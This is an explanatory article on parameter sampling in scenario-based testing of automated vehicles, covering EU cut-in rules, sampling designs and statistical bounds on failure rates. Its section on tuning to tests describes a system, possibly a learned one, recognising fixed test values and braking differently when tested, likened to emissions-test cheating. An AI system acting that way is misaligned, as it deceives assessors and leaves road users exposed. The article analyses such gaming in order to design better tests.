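# Parameter sampling in scenario-based testing of automated vehicles

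## How a traffic situation becomes a test

Scenario-based testing assesses automated vehicles in defined traffic situations, such as another car pulling into the lane just ahead. Before running such a test, testers must choose values for the speed of each car, the gap between them, and the moment the manoeuvre begins. This choice is called parameter sampling. Some testers fix the values once and apply them to every vehicle, while others draw new ones from a range each time. The approach affects how much testers can infer from a pass about untested situations, and how easily a vehicle can come to do well on the test but badly in slightly different situations.

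The system under test is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed the system. A driver assistance system such as adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, does only part of the driving and leaves a human in charge. In a fully automated vehicle, no human is ready to correct a late reaction, so evidence of the system's safety must exist before the vehicle carries passengers.

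### Why distance alone is not enough

Manufacturers have long collected that evidence for driver assistance systems by driving many kilometres on test grounds and public roads. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) rejects this approach for higher levels of automation on grounds of cost. The EU's approval rule for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), contains an indicative safety level of one death per ten million hours of operation. The accompanying guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), stresses that this figure is only an example and that each manufacturer must set and justify its own criterion, but it indicates how much driving would be needed. A thousand test cars running day and night would take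 about fourteen months to cover ten million hours. At that rate, engineers would expect one death, which is too few to support a reliable estimate. If they changed the software halfway through, they would also have to argue that the earlier hours still counted.

Most of those hours would also be uneventful. A car on a motorway may drive for a long time before another vehicle cuts in dangerously close. Menzel and colleagues propose replacing distance-based testing with deliberately varied situations, so that the hard ones come up as often as the tester wants.

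Distance driven still matters because testers can only write down situations that somebody has imagined or recorded, and real traffic produces others. The EU rule therefore combines scenarios with reporting from vehicles in service. A manufacturer that departs from the rule's scenario parameters must support its assumptions with field data.

### Who tests, and where

Manufacturers do most of the testing, first during development and again when they gather evidence for approval. The EU rule sets a minimum set of scenarios, and the manufacturer must identify any others that belong to its ODD and document how it found them. A national authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation that acts on the authority's behalf), then handles type approval, the official certification of a vehicle type before sale. These bodies assess the manufacturer's documentation and verify it through what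 the European Commission calls "targeted spot checks and tests". They do not repeat the whole test programme, but they may test any performance requirement they choose.

Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating body, is separate from the approval process and cannot keep a model off the market. Its tests of motorway assistance systems include cut-ins with set speeds and timing. *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), a summary by the test equipment maker Humanetics, describes one in which the car under test travels at 120 km/h and a dummy car at 70 km/h moves in ahead of it, 1.5 seconds from a collision.

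The test cases a tester can choose differ between simulation, test tracks and public roads. In simulation, a manufacturer can run thousands of variants of one situation, including those that end in a crash, but the results are only as reliable as the models of sensors, tyres and other drivers. The EU rule therefore devotes a separate part of the assessment to the credibility of the virtual tools. On a track, the vehicle is real and the other car is usually a soft target. Each run takes time to set up, so testers can run only a small number of cases, and their choice of cases matters a good deal. On a public road, everything is real, but the tester cannot make another car cut in at a chosen gap.

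### From words to numbers

People in different parts of a development project need scenarios described in different ways. Safety experts looking for hazards need sentences they can discuss, engineers writing technical requirements need quantities with limits, and testers need exact values to make a run repeatable. Menzel and colleagues derived these needs from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. They concluded that no single form of description could meet all of them, so they proposed describing the same scenario at three levels of detail.

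A functional scenario describes a traffic situation in words, without numbers. For example, a car follows a truck through a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. The words have to come from an agreed vocabulary, so that "follows" and "two-lane motorway" mean the same thing to every expert.

A logical scenario describes the same situation using parameters with ranges. The curve has a range of radii, the lanes have a range of widths, and the car and the truck each have a range of positions along the road. A logical scenario can also include a probability distribution for each parameter, which expresses how often its values occur in reality, and relations between parameters. Some relations are strict conditions, such as the requirement that the truck be further along the road than the car following it. Others are correlations, such as the one between lane width and curve radius.

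A concrete scenario is a logical scenario with one value chosen for every parameter. Testers can run only concrete scenarios on a track or in a simulator. When parameter ranges are continuous, testers can derive as many concrete scenarios as they want by making the steps between values smaller, which creates the problem of sampling.

A test case is essentially a concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria. The scenario alone describes what happens around the vehicle, but not what the vehicle should do. To turn it into a test case, Menzel and colleagues add the expected behaviour of the system and the infrastructure on which the test will run. By their summary, ISO 26262 also requires an identifier, a reference to the item being verified, the system's configuration, the environmental conditions, the input data over time, and the acceptable variation in the expected behaviour.

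### The cut-in

The cut-in is a convenient running example because much of its difficulty depends on two numbers. In its functional scenario, an automated vehicle drives in its lane and a slower car from the next lane moves in ahead of it.

The first number is the relative speed, how much faster the automated vehicle travels than the car that cuts in. The second is the time to collision (TTC), the time until the two would collide if neither changed speed or path. For two cars in line, the TTC is the gap between them divided by their relative speed, so a gap of 10 metres that shrinks by 5 metres every second gives a TTC of 2 seconds.

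The EU rule uses these two numbers to set a boundary. The vehicle must avoid the collision if the TTC is at or above a certain value. TTC is measured from the moment the other car has come more than 30 cm into the lane, and the obligation applies only if that car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The table gives the rule's values, with the corresponding gap in metres calculated for the ordinary case.

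| Relative speed (km/h) | TTC boundary, no standing or unfastened passengers (s) | Gap at that TTC (m, approx.) | TTC boundary, standing or unfastened passengers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 4 | 1.32 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 40 | 1.18 | 13 | 2.47 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 20 | 3.05 |
| 60 | 1.64 | 27 | 3.63 |

The numbers follow from how a car brakes. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) gives the formula as it stood in the draft of the rule. In the symbols of the final version it is

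TTC = v / (2β) + τ/2 + ρ

where v is the relative speed in metres per second, β the maximum deceleration, τ the time the brakes take to build up to it, and ρ the delay before braking begins. For a vehicle without standing or unfastened passengers the final rule assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², a build-up of 0.3 seconds and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The formula then shrinks to v/12 + 0.25, and this matches all six values in the table to two decimals.

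Each term corresponds to a distance. At a relative speed of 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, the gap closes by 0.83 m during the 0.1-second delay. Because braking force builds up gradually, the gap closes by another 1.25 m, about as much as in 0.15 seconds without braking. Braking from 8.33 m/s to zero relative speed at 6 m/s² takes 5.79 m. The total is 7.87 m, which takes 0.94 seconds to cover at 8.33 m/s. A vehicle that meets the rule exactly at the boundary therefore closes almost the whole gap and just avoids touching the other car. Standing or unbelted passengers cannot withstand such hard braking, so the rule uses only 2.4 m/s² for them, which raises the boundary.

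Below the boundary, the vehicle is no longer presumed able to avoid the collision, and the aim may become reducing its severity. The first revision of the rule kept the boundary except for vehicles that park themselves in car parks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), these vehicles must avoid every collision with a road user cutting in, whatever the TTC.

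### The parameter space

A logical scenario's parameter space is the set of all combinations of values it allows. For the cut-in, this space can be drawn as a graph with relative speed on the horizontal axis, from 10 to 60 km/h, and TTC on the vertical axis, from zero to, say, 3 seconds. Each point is one concrete scenario. The EU boundary is a straight line that rises by about 0.23 seconds for every 10 km/h. The vehicle must not collide in any cut-in above this line. The easiest of these are in the top left corner, where the other car is only slightly slower and TTC is high.

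The sheet may contain points at which a given system collides although it should not. Together, these points make up the system's failure region. The region might lie along the boundary line, as expected if the brakes respond a little too slowly, or it might be a patch surrounded by safe points, if the software mishandles one particular combination of values. The tester does not know the region's shape and learns about it by testing one point at a time.

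Two axes are a drastic simplification. The boundary depends only on the difference between the two speeds, so a vehicle at 100 km/h behind a car at 60 km/h sits at the same point as a vehicle at 40 km/h behind a stationary one, although the two cases are very different for the sensors. To stage either case, the tester must also choose how quickly the other car moves sideways, what kind of vehicle it is, how wet the road is and where the sun is. Each of these can become a further axis. With ten values on each axis, two axes give a hundred combinations and six give a million. Some combinations are impossible because the parameters are linked. For example, a vehicle at 40 km/h cannot close at 60 km/h on a car that cuts in unless that car is reversing.

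Sampling cannot recover situations that the logical scenario excludes. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* calls the 30 cm threshold arbitrary because it excludes everyday dangerous situations in which a car intrudes less deeply. A tester who samples only cut-ins deeper than 30 cm will never test these situations, however many samples they draw.

### Two testers

Suppose two testers examine the same vehicle against the same boundary. The first uses a fixed test set, which consists of the six speeds in the table, each with a TTC 0.1 seconds above the tabulated value. Her tests appear as six dots just above the line, in the same places for every vehicle and every year. For each run, the second tester randomly draws a relative speed between 10 and 60 km/h and then a TTC between the boundary and 3 seconds. His dots are scattered across the upper part of the sheet and will be in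 different places next year.

Suppose the vehicle has a flaw that makes it brake too late whenever the relative speed is between 43 and 47 km/h and the TTC is below 1.6 seconds. The first tester goes from 40 km/h straight to 50, so the vehicle passes, and it would pass again if she repeated the six runs a thousand times. The second tester could find the flaw on any run, but the chance is small. If all values in his ranges are equally likely, about one draw in seventy falls into the failure region, so after six runs he too will most probably report a pass.

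The first tester's approach also has advantages. Every manufacturer who takes her test faces the same conditions, and she can choose only the values that make the task hardest, while the second tester spends many of his runs on easy cut-ins. The second tester can still repeat a run if he records the speed and TTC he drew, because those values define a concrete scenario like any other.

### Ways of choosing the points

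The rule by which a tester chooses concrete scenarios from the parameter space is the sampling design. Four designs are common:

- Grid sampling takes values at regular steps along every axis and tests all their combinations.
- Random sampling draws each scenario by chance, with all values equally likely or with weights that follow real traffic.
- Stratified sampling divides the space into cells, for instance slow and fast cut-ins at short and long TTC, and draws some scenarios from each cell.
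- Search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, usually moving towards the points at which the vehicle came closest to failing.

The first tester varies the speed in regular steps but tests only one TTC at each speed, so her six dots are not a full grid. Testers also pick points by engineering judgement. Menzel and colleagues cite work by Fabian Schuldt, who proposed borrowing two techniques from software testing. In one, the tester sorts values into equivalence classes, groups within which she expects the system to behave similarly, and tests one value from each. In the other, she concentrates on values at the edges of the ranges. Both techniques produce a short, systematic list of tests, but they don't measure how much of the space the list covers. Equivalence classes also depend on an expectation about the system that the test may never check. A tester who put 40 to 50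 km/h into one class would have missed the flaw just described.

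## How a system comes to fit the tests it is given

The flaw between 43 and 47 km/h could arise by accident, but testing could also produce it. Engineers see which cases their system fails, change the system and run the same cases again. The vehicle gets better at the tested points but may not improve between them. Any process that improves results on the test cases more than performance around them counts as tuning to the tests, even if no one intends it.

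*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) applies Beizer's "pesticide paradox" (1990), an idea from software testing, to automated vehicles. A team that reruns one simulation and fixes bugs until it passes has removed the bugs that this simulation can find. Other bugs remain, and some may appear in situations that differ only subtly from the test cases. The paper concludes that engineers need additional simulation input to validate a fix.

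### Six routes to a better score

Rerunning the same cases is only one way a system can come to fit its tests. The table lists six ways and shows how drawing fresh parameter values for each assessment affects them.

| Route | Does it need bad intent? | What fresh parameter values do |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises a test | Usually | Weaken it |
| Engineers adjust thresholds at the known test points | No | Block it |
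| A learned system trains on the test scenarios or close copies | No | Weaken it |
| Developers keep or drop versions by their score on the same cases | No | Block it, if the draw comes after the choice |
| The system fits the dummy target or the simulator | No | Leave it untouched |
| The manufacturer narrows the declared ODD to what the tests cover | No, though the choice is deliberate | Leave it untouched |

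A vehicle can recognise a test by its parameter values if they never change. In the Euro NCAP cut-in described earlier, the car under test always travels at 120 km/h and the dummy at 70 km/h. A programmer could write a rule that prepares the brakes whenever these two speeds occur together. That would be deliberate deception, like the diesel-car software that recognised emissions tests. A learned system might pick up such a cue without anyone intending it, if its training data included many test-track runs in which hard braking was always right. Varying the speeds removes this cue, but the location of the track, the empty road and the shape of the dummy still identify the test.

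An emergency braking function brakes when its confidence that another car is moving into the lane exceeds a threshold. With a low threshold it brakes early, but also for cars that only drift towards the line. Suppose the vehicle brakes too late in the test at 50 km/h, so the engineers lower the threshold for relative speeds of 48 km/h and above. If an earlier repair at 40 km/h reached up to 42, the flaw remains between 42 and 48 km/h. The engineers did not cheat, since adjusting a threshold after a failed test and confirming the fix is ordinary engineering. Fresh test values prevent this because the engineers cannot know in advance which speeds to repair.

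A learned system's behaviour comes from training on examples instead of written rules. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, calls machine learning "prone to gaming and brittleness". Test scenarios can end up in the training data without anyone intending to cheat. Koopman, Hierons, Khastgir and colleagues (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, want every developer to have access to a library of scenario test cases, and they expect such scenarios to be used for development as well as verification. A system that has memorised particular cases gains nothing from them once the parameter values change. However, training on thousands of variants of the cut-in will still raise its score on the next random cut-in. That improvement is real within the sampled space, but it may not carry over to other kinds of traffic situation. The US Department of Defense's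 guidance on testing AI-enabled systems, the *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), lists sensitivity to small input changes and high-dimensional parameter spaces among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests.

Choosing between versions by their test scores can fit a system to its tests even if nobody looks at the test cases. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of the software, each of which handles 90 per cent of the parameter space, and scores them all on the same 50 randomly chosen cases. If their failures are independent, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the best version passes at least 48 of the 50. The developer keeps that version in good faith, but it will pass only 90 per cent of new cases on average. Testing it on a new random sample gives an unbiased estimate of its pass rate, but only as long as the developer doesn't use the result to choose again.

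A system can also come to fit the test apparatus, which is harder to notice. The soft target used on a track may look different from a real car to a radar or camera, so a system developed mostly against it may become better at braking for the dummy than for real cars. In simulation, a system can similarly come to fit modelled drivers who all follow a few simple rules. Koopman and colleagues describe simulations in which a noise model replaces the perception software so that tests run much faster than real time. Passing such a test is weak evidence of how the system would handle a car that its cameras fail to detect. Sampling more speeds doesn't solve these problems, because every run still uses the same dummy or simulator.

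Testers can counter this by comparing results from different kinds of test apparatus. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) generated test cases in simulation and ran selected ones with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial testing ground. They report that simulation can be effective at identifying cases worth running on the track. Testers can also look inside the system. Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, recommend observability points in the architecture, so that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason". With a log from such a point, testers might be able to tell whether the vehicle braked because it detected a car or because it reacted to some oddity of the dummy.

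A manufacturer can also change the parameter space instead of the vehicle. If a system brakes late for cut-ins on wet roads, its maker can declare an ODD of dry roads only. This is the responsible choice if the vehicle then does not operate in the wet. It becomes tuning if the declaration only keeps the hard cases out of the test and the vehicle still encounters them in service. Sampling fresh values does not prevent this, because the tester draws them from the space the manufacturer declared. Koopman and colleagues therefore count an incomplete or inaccurate ODD description among the defects that validation must address. They would also require further certification before a vehicle may operate outside its ODD.

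### Why a fresh draw is hard to prepare for

Koopman and colleagues propose that certification authorities independently verify "a randomized subset" of the manufacturer's own design verification. They state this as a requirement. The case for drawing the values afresh rests on elementary probability:

1. The manufacturer freezes the system and makes no further changes before the test.
2. The tester then draws values from the whole parameter space. Nothing in the system can depend on these values, because nobody knew them when the manufacturer froze it.
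3. The chance that a drawn case falls into the failure region therefore equals the region's share of the space, counted with the weights used in the draw.
4. Before the freeze, the manufacturer can raise its expected score only by reducing that share, which means making the vehicle handle more of the space.

This still holds if the tester publishes the ranges and the distribution in advance. Suppose engineers repair the vehicle's response to the cut-in only within 1 km/h and 0.05 seconds of the first tester's six points. The vehicle will pass her fixed test set every time, but only about 1 per cent of the second tester's random draws would fall in the repaired areas. Even knowing the ranges, the engineers could prepare for his tests only by adding repairs until they covered every combination in the ranges, and by then the vehicle would brake in time in all of them.

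A manufacturer can tell from a published distribution which situations are unlikely to be tested. Failures in those situations are unlikely to affect the result, so a manufacturer short of time may not work on them. If the weights reflect only how often situations occur in traffic, the neglected ones will include rare cut-ins that could kill someone. Koopman and colleagues argue that the distribution should reflect both the probability of a situation and the size of the possible loss, because rare but potentially fatal scenarios would otherwise appear too seldom.

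The freeze is just as important, because once the manufacturer changes the software, the old draw is a list of known cases like any other. Koopman, Kane and Black argue similarly that a developer should generally claim no credit for road experience gathered before the last change that could affect safety-relevant behaviour, since a bug fix can introduce a new bug. To rule that out by road testing alone, the developer would have to start testing again from zero after every fix. Drawing a new sample of simulated cases takes far less work than repeating millions of kilometres. For software updates, Koopman and colleagues suggest a statistically significant sample that mixes newly generated cases with regression tests, which repeat old cases to check that nothing has broken.

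The "whole space" contains only the variables that somebody thought to include. In the same conference paper, Koopman, Kane and Black imagine a system that has learned from an accidental correlation to predict from a person's shirt colour whether they will step into the street. If shirt colour is not a parameter, the tester can keep drawing new walking speeds and distances without ever varying it. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a similar failure. Training data from fair weather contained nobody in a yellow raincoat, and the system learned to classify anything yellow as a road sign. Random sampling finds such faults only when the unlisted variable happens to change between runs.

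### Secret sets, fresh draws and assessors' choices

Authorities have other ways to stop manufacturers from preparing for particular cases. They can keep a fixed test set secret, or let an assessor choose the values on the day of the test. Either can surprise a manufacturer the first time, but with repeated use, secret sets, fresh draws and assessors' choices become less effective at different rates and for different reasons.

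Koopman and colleagues base much of their UK proposal on secrecy. Developers would submit scenarios they have discovered to the certification authority and could keep them private. Independent test houses would then run every candidate system in simulation against the full catalogue, public and private. A developer whose system failed a private scenario would learn only the general nature of the failure, for instance that it involved an interaction with a cyclist. Koopman and colleagues expect such feedback to encourage general improvement rather than "gaming" a solution to one scenario. They also warn that the authority must not fail a vendor over highly unlikely scenarios whose details the vendor never sees.

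Each use of a secret test set reveals something about its contents. Even a pass or fail result is enough for a developer to choose between versions. On a track, the vehicle's own sensors record the other car's speed and distance, so the manufacturer can learn the exact values. Under the UK proposal, whoever submits a private scenario also knows what is in it, and component suppliers could license their accepted scenarios to companies seeking certification. A company that bought enough licences could develop its system on part of the secret set.

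If parameter values are drawn afresh for each test, the tester can publish them afterwards without weakening later tests. The parts that stay constant between draws, such as the list of logical scenarios, the ranges and the dummy, become less effective over time as manufacturers fit their systems to them. After several years of tests with random cut-ins, manufacturers may handle cut-ins very well and still neglect a situation that is missing from the list. Random draws also offer less protection when there are few possible values. Ten speeds and ten values of TTC make only a hundred cases, and a manufacturer can prepare for all of them. Repeated attempts at the test are a separate problem, because each one gives the system another chance to pass by luck.

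An assessor who chooses her own parameter values can target a suspected weakness, such as slow braking around 45 km/h in the manufacturer's documents, whereas a random draw cannot. The EU rule allows this. But habit makes her choices predictable. She may prefer round numbers, return to cases that caught earlier vehicles, or favour whatever is quick to set up, and a manufacturer that has been through several assessments can learn the pattern. Her results also cannot be used to estimate what share of the parameter space the vehicle would pass, because her values have no known probability of selection.

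Koopman, Kane and Black point out a further difficulty with human choice. A learned system may classify the world differently from people, so a test plan can look complete to its writer and still miss significant aspects of the system. Their example is a test in which a white man of average build, in neutral summer clothing, crosses a street. They argue that passing this test tends to show minimum rather than robust capability. An assessor who varies the pedestrian's walking speed but always uses the same mannequin has the same problem.

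UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it evaluates a product through a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, states that an independent assessor is necessary but need not come from outside the company. Koopman encourages companies to use a third party anyway, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Such an audit can find that a claim lacks evidence, but someone still has to run new test cases to find out whether the vehicle merely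 fits the old ones.

### Repeatability and equal treatment

Engineers may object that a random test is not repeatable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) holds that test results must be reproducible to confirm that they are valid. Koopman and colleagues point to the mobile phone industry, where a new test case normally enters the certification programme only after two separate organisations have shown that they can run it. A procedure that produces different cases every time seems to fail this requirement.

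But only the choice of values is random, so a tester who has recorded them can stage the same cut-in again. For large simulated samples, the tester need only record the seed, the number from which a random number generator starts, because the same generator always produces the same sequence of values from the same seed. The manufacturer must not be able to predict or obtain the seed before the freeze, or it could work out the whole test in advance.

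Recording the values makes the scenario repeatable, but the outcome may still vary. Koopman and colleagues note that an automated vehicle can behave differently in apparently identical tests, for instance because two processes in its software finish in a different order. They recommend running a single case several times where necessary and, if possible, working out how many runs a given level of confidence requires. Fixed test sets also need repeated runs. Koopman, Kane and Black add that a credible safety argument will probably have to show that the system passed each type of test by operating safely and not by chance.

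After a failure, the manufacturer also needs the recorded values to find the fault and check the repair, and it can then add the failed case to its regression tests. A pass on that case after the repair shows only that the vehicle no longer fails there. To learn whether the vehicle has improved in the surrounding region of the parameter space, the tester must draw new values.

Manufacturers may object that random draws treat them unequally. With small samples the objection is reasonable, because a vehicle may fail after an unlucky draw. A cut-in counts as tight here if its TTC is within half a second of the EU boundary. If the second tester makes six random draws for each vehicle, about one vehicle in six will face no tight cut-ins, and about one in five will face three or more.

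Stratified sampling removes most of this luck if every vehicle is tested on the same number of cases from each cell. The exact values differ, but the mix of difficulty is about the same. Some luck remains within each cell, and smaller cells reduce it but require more runs.

Alternatively, the tester can give all competitors the same new draw. This makes the results directly comparable, but every competitor must freeze its system before the draw, and the values must stay secret until the last vehicle has been tested. A rating programme that tests a group of cars together could do this. An approval authority would find it harder because vehicles arrive throughout the year. If it used one draw all year, it would have a secret fixed set again, and later applicants could learn the values from earlier ones.

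Fixed sets can be unfair as well. The UK proposal encourages developers to submit scenarios to raise the standard their competitors must meet, and a developer has an incentive to pick situations that its own system already handles. Koopman and colleagues suggest one check: accepting a scenario into the catalogue once more than one developer has passed it.

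## What probability theory says about a pass

Suppose the two testers now examine a vehicle with a different flaw. It brakes too late when the relative speed is between 32.5 and 37.5 km/h and the TTC is in the lower half of the second tester's range. At 35 km/h, the lower half runs from the EU boundary of 1.06 seconds to about 2 seconds. One in ten of the second tester's draws has a speed in this band, and half of those have a short enough TTC, so each draw has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the failure region.

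The manufacturer has tuned the vehicle to the first tester's six cases. Her tests skip the speeds between 30 and 40 km/h, so she will never find the flaw. The vehicle does pass all six cases, but without further assumptions that result supports no claim about the speeds between them.

### The chance of finding a flaw

A single random draw misses a failure region of share p with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one lands in the region is therefore

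1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, the second tester has a 26 per cent chance of finding the flaw in six draws, 64 per cent in 20 and 95 per cent in 59. With p = 0.01, the chance in 20 draws is only 18 per cent, and he needs 299 draws to reach 95 per cent. The table gives the number of draws for several sizes of region.

| Share of sampled probability in the failure region | Draws for a 50% chance of finding it | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% |
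|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

His chance of finding the flaw also depends on how he spreads the 20 runs. If he divides the speeds into 20 equal bands and makes one run in each, two bands fall within the flaw's speed range, and each gives him an even chance of a short enough TTC. This stratified sampling raises his chance from 64 to 75 per cent. On a track, where changing the speed takes time, he might prefer to draw only four speeds and run five random TTCs at each. He would still make 20 runs, but his chance would fall to 33 per cent, because he would miss the flaw whenever all four speeds lay outside its range.

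With a grid, the result depends on where the points fall. Six evenly spaced speeds from 10 to 60 km/h miss the flaw every time. Five evenly spaced speeds over the same range include 35 km/h, so combining them with four evenly spaced TTCs would always find it. A grid is certain to find a flaw only if the flaw is wider than the grid's steps along every axis.

### How much a clean result supports

In practice, the tester doesn't know p. He has a number of passes and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which n passes in a row would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper bound

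p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The upper bound is 39 per cent after six passes, 14 per cent after 20 and 1 per cent after 299. After 20 passes, the second tester therefore cannot rule out that the vehicle fails in one cut-in out of eight.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, use the same calculation for miles driven without a failure. They caution that the 95 per cent is a confidence level, not the probability that this particular vehicle's failure rate is below the bound. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain that the confidence statement means a clean result would have had at most a 5 per cent chance if the failure rate were above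 the bound. To calculate the probability that the vehicle is safe, the tester also needs a prior probability, estimated before the test.

The prior can change the conclusion a good deal. If half of all vehicles submitted for testing have the 5 per cent flaw and the rest have no flaw, a vehicle that passes 59 random cut-ins has about a 5 per cent probability of being flawed. If nine in ten have the flaw, the probability after the same 59 passes is about 30 per cent.

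When some runs fail, the tester can use the binomial distribution directly. For k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures falls to 5 per cent:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) n! / (i! (n − i)!) · p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

One failure in 20 runs raises the upper bound from 14 to 22 per cent. The exact two-sided interval, which allots 2.5 per cent to each side, puts the failure rate between 0.1 and 25 per cent for one failure in 20, and between 0.6 and 8.5 per cent for three in 100. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) remark in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that a plain success ratio can be adequate for comfort functions but might be a poor choice for safety goals. The interval for one failure in 20 shows one reason, since a 95 per cent success ratio is compatible with a vehicle that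 fails a quarter of the time.

To keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 5 per cent, the tester needs 59 runs if none fail, 93 if one fails and 124 if two fail. The tester has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If the plan is 59 runs and the tester extends it to 93 after seeing one failure, a vehicle with a true failure rate of 5 per cent passes with probability 7.5 per cent instead of 5.

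### What the failure rate refers to

The upper bound applies to the failure rate under the distribution the tester drew from. If the second tester confined his draws to TTCs within half a second of the boundary, every draw in the faulty speed band would fail, and the same vehicle would have a failure rate of 10 per cent instead of 5. If he weighted his draws by recorded traffic, where very tight cut-ins may be rare, the rate could be far lower. Each rate is correct for its own distribution, so a rate reported without its distribution is hard to interpret. A light touch at low speed and a fatal crash also count equally towards the rate, unless the pass criteria separate them.

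The result also applies only to the version tested. Zhao and colleagues note that a fatal failure during road testing would require a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

Finally, the formula assumes independent draws. The tester with four speeds and five TTCs at each has 20 results, but he can't use 3/20 as his bound, because runs at the same speed tend to pass or fail together. A batch run on one sunny afternoon has a similar problem if the vehicle's weakness is low light. The 3/n bound still holds for stratified draws if each cell holds the same share of the probability and gets one draw, because the chance that a flawed vehicle passes every run is then never higher than with independent draws. In that case the bound is slightly cautious.

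### When a grid covers the gaps

The first tester can conclude much more if she knows that the vehicle's performance is monotonic, meaning that a vehicle which copes with one cut-in also copes with every easier one, with a lower relative speed, a longer TTC or both. A pass at 40 km/h with a TTC of 1.28 seconds then covers every cut-in at up to 40 km/h with at least that TTC. Her six passes cover about 89 per cent of the second tester's space, leaving only narrow strips just above the EU boundary. Without this knowledge, six passes at random points show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 39 per cent.

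The flaw at 35 km/h breaks this rule. At a TTC of 1.28 seconds, the vehicle avoids the collision at 40 km/h but not at 35 km/h, which ought to be easier. If she assumed monotonic behaviour without checking, her six tests would give her false assurance about a region she had never tested.

A weaker assumption is that performance changes slowly. To use it, she has to measure a margin, such as the gap left when the vehicle has stopped closing on the other car, and know how fast that margin can change. If 1.2 metres remain at both 30 and 40 km/h, and the gap changes by at most 0.2 metres per km/h, then at least 0.2 metres must remain at 35 km/h. If it can change by 0.3 metres per km/h, a collision at 35 km/h is no longer ruled out, and she needs a test between the two speeds. Her two measurements cannot establish the limit on the rate of change, so she has to get it from another source, such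 as the physics of the brakes.

Neurohr and colleagues observe that scenario-based testing often assumes such smoothness, and they want evidence wherever a test relies on it. Engineers may have that evidence for tyres and brakes. It is harder to get for perception software, which usually relies on machine learning, because small changes in the input can make a learned classifier give the wrong answer. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish errors in estimating an object's state, detecting it and classifying it. An error in estimated speed may grow gradually as conditions get worse, but an object is either detected or missed, so the vehicle may detect a car at one angle and miss it at a slightly different one.

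Planning software can also change its behaviour abruptly. A planner might brake for cut-ins up to a certain relative speed and change lanes above it. Both manoeuvres may work far from that threshold, but near it the planner may be slow to choose between them. Tests well above or below the threshold would not reveal this delay. Hoss and colleagues also report the argument that developers can fully specify a learned perception system only by its training data, and that testing it is therefore incomplete in general.

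A finer grid has smaller gaps, but the computing time grows quickly as parameters are added. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, which would take a single computer about 116 days at ten seconds per simulation. With twenty values each, there would be 64 million combinations. Neurohr and colleagues add that any such grid leaves gaps where safety violations may go undiscovered, and that overly fine steps can produce many redundant tests.

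The number of random draws needed for a given upper bound on the failure rate does not depend on the number of parameters. With 299 passes, the second tester can bound the failure rate at 1 per cent whether his scenario has two parameters or sixty. But a flaw that occurs only when each of the six parameters falls within one particular tenth of its range occupies a millionth of the space. He would need about three million draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so random sampling, too, needs a very large number of tests to find very narrow flaws.

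### Fresh attempts after a failure

A vehicle with the 5 per cent flaw passes 20 random cut-ins with probability 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If the manufacturer may try again after a failure, each time with 20 new draws, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.36)^3 ≈ 74 per cent

With five attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to 89 per cent, even though nobody has tuned anything and each attempt uses newly drawn parameters. An authority that records only the final pass will therefore overestimate what the test has shown.

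If the vehicle has not changed, the tester can pool the draws from all attempts. Sixty draws with no failures would be strong evidence, because a vehicle that fails on 5 per cent of draws has a less than 5 per cent chance of achieving that. If the manufacturer has repaired the vehicle, pooling would be unfair because the earlier failures belong to an older version. The authority can instead limit the number of attempts in advance and make each one harder. If each attempt requires 80 draws without a failure, a vehicle that still fails on 5 per cent of draws has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing at least one of three attempts. This only works if the authority knows about every attempt, including any at another test house.

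### Repairs on the same cases

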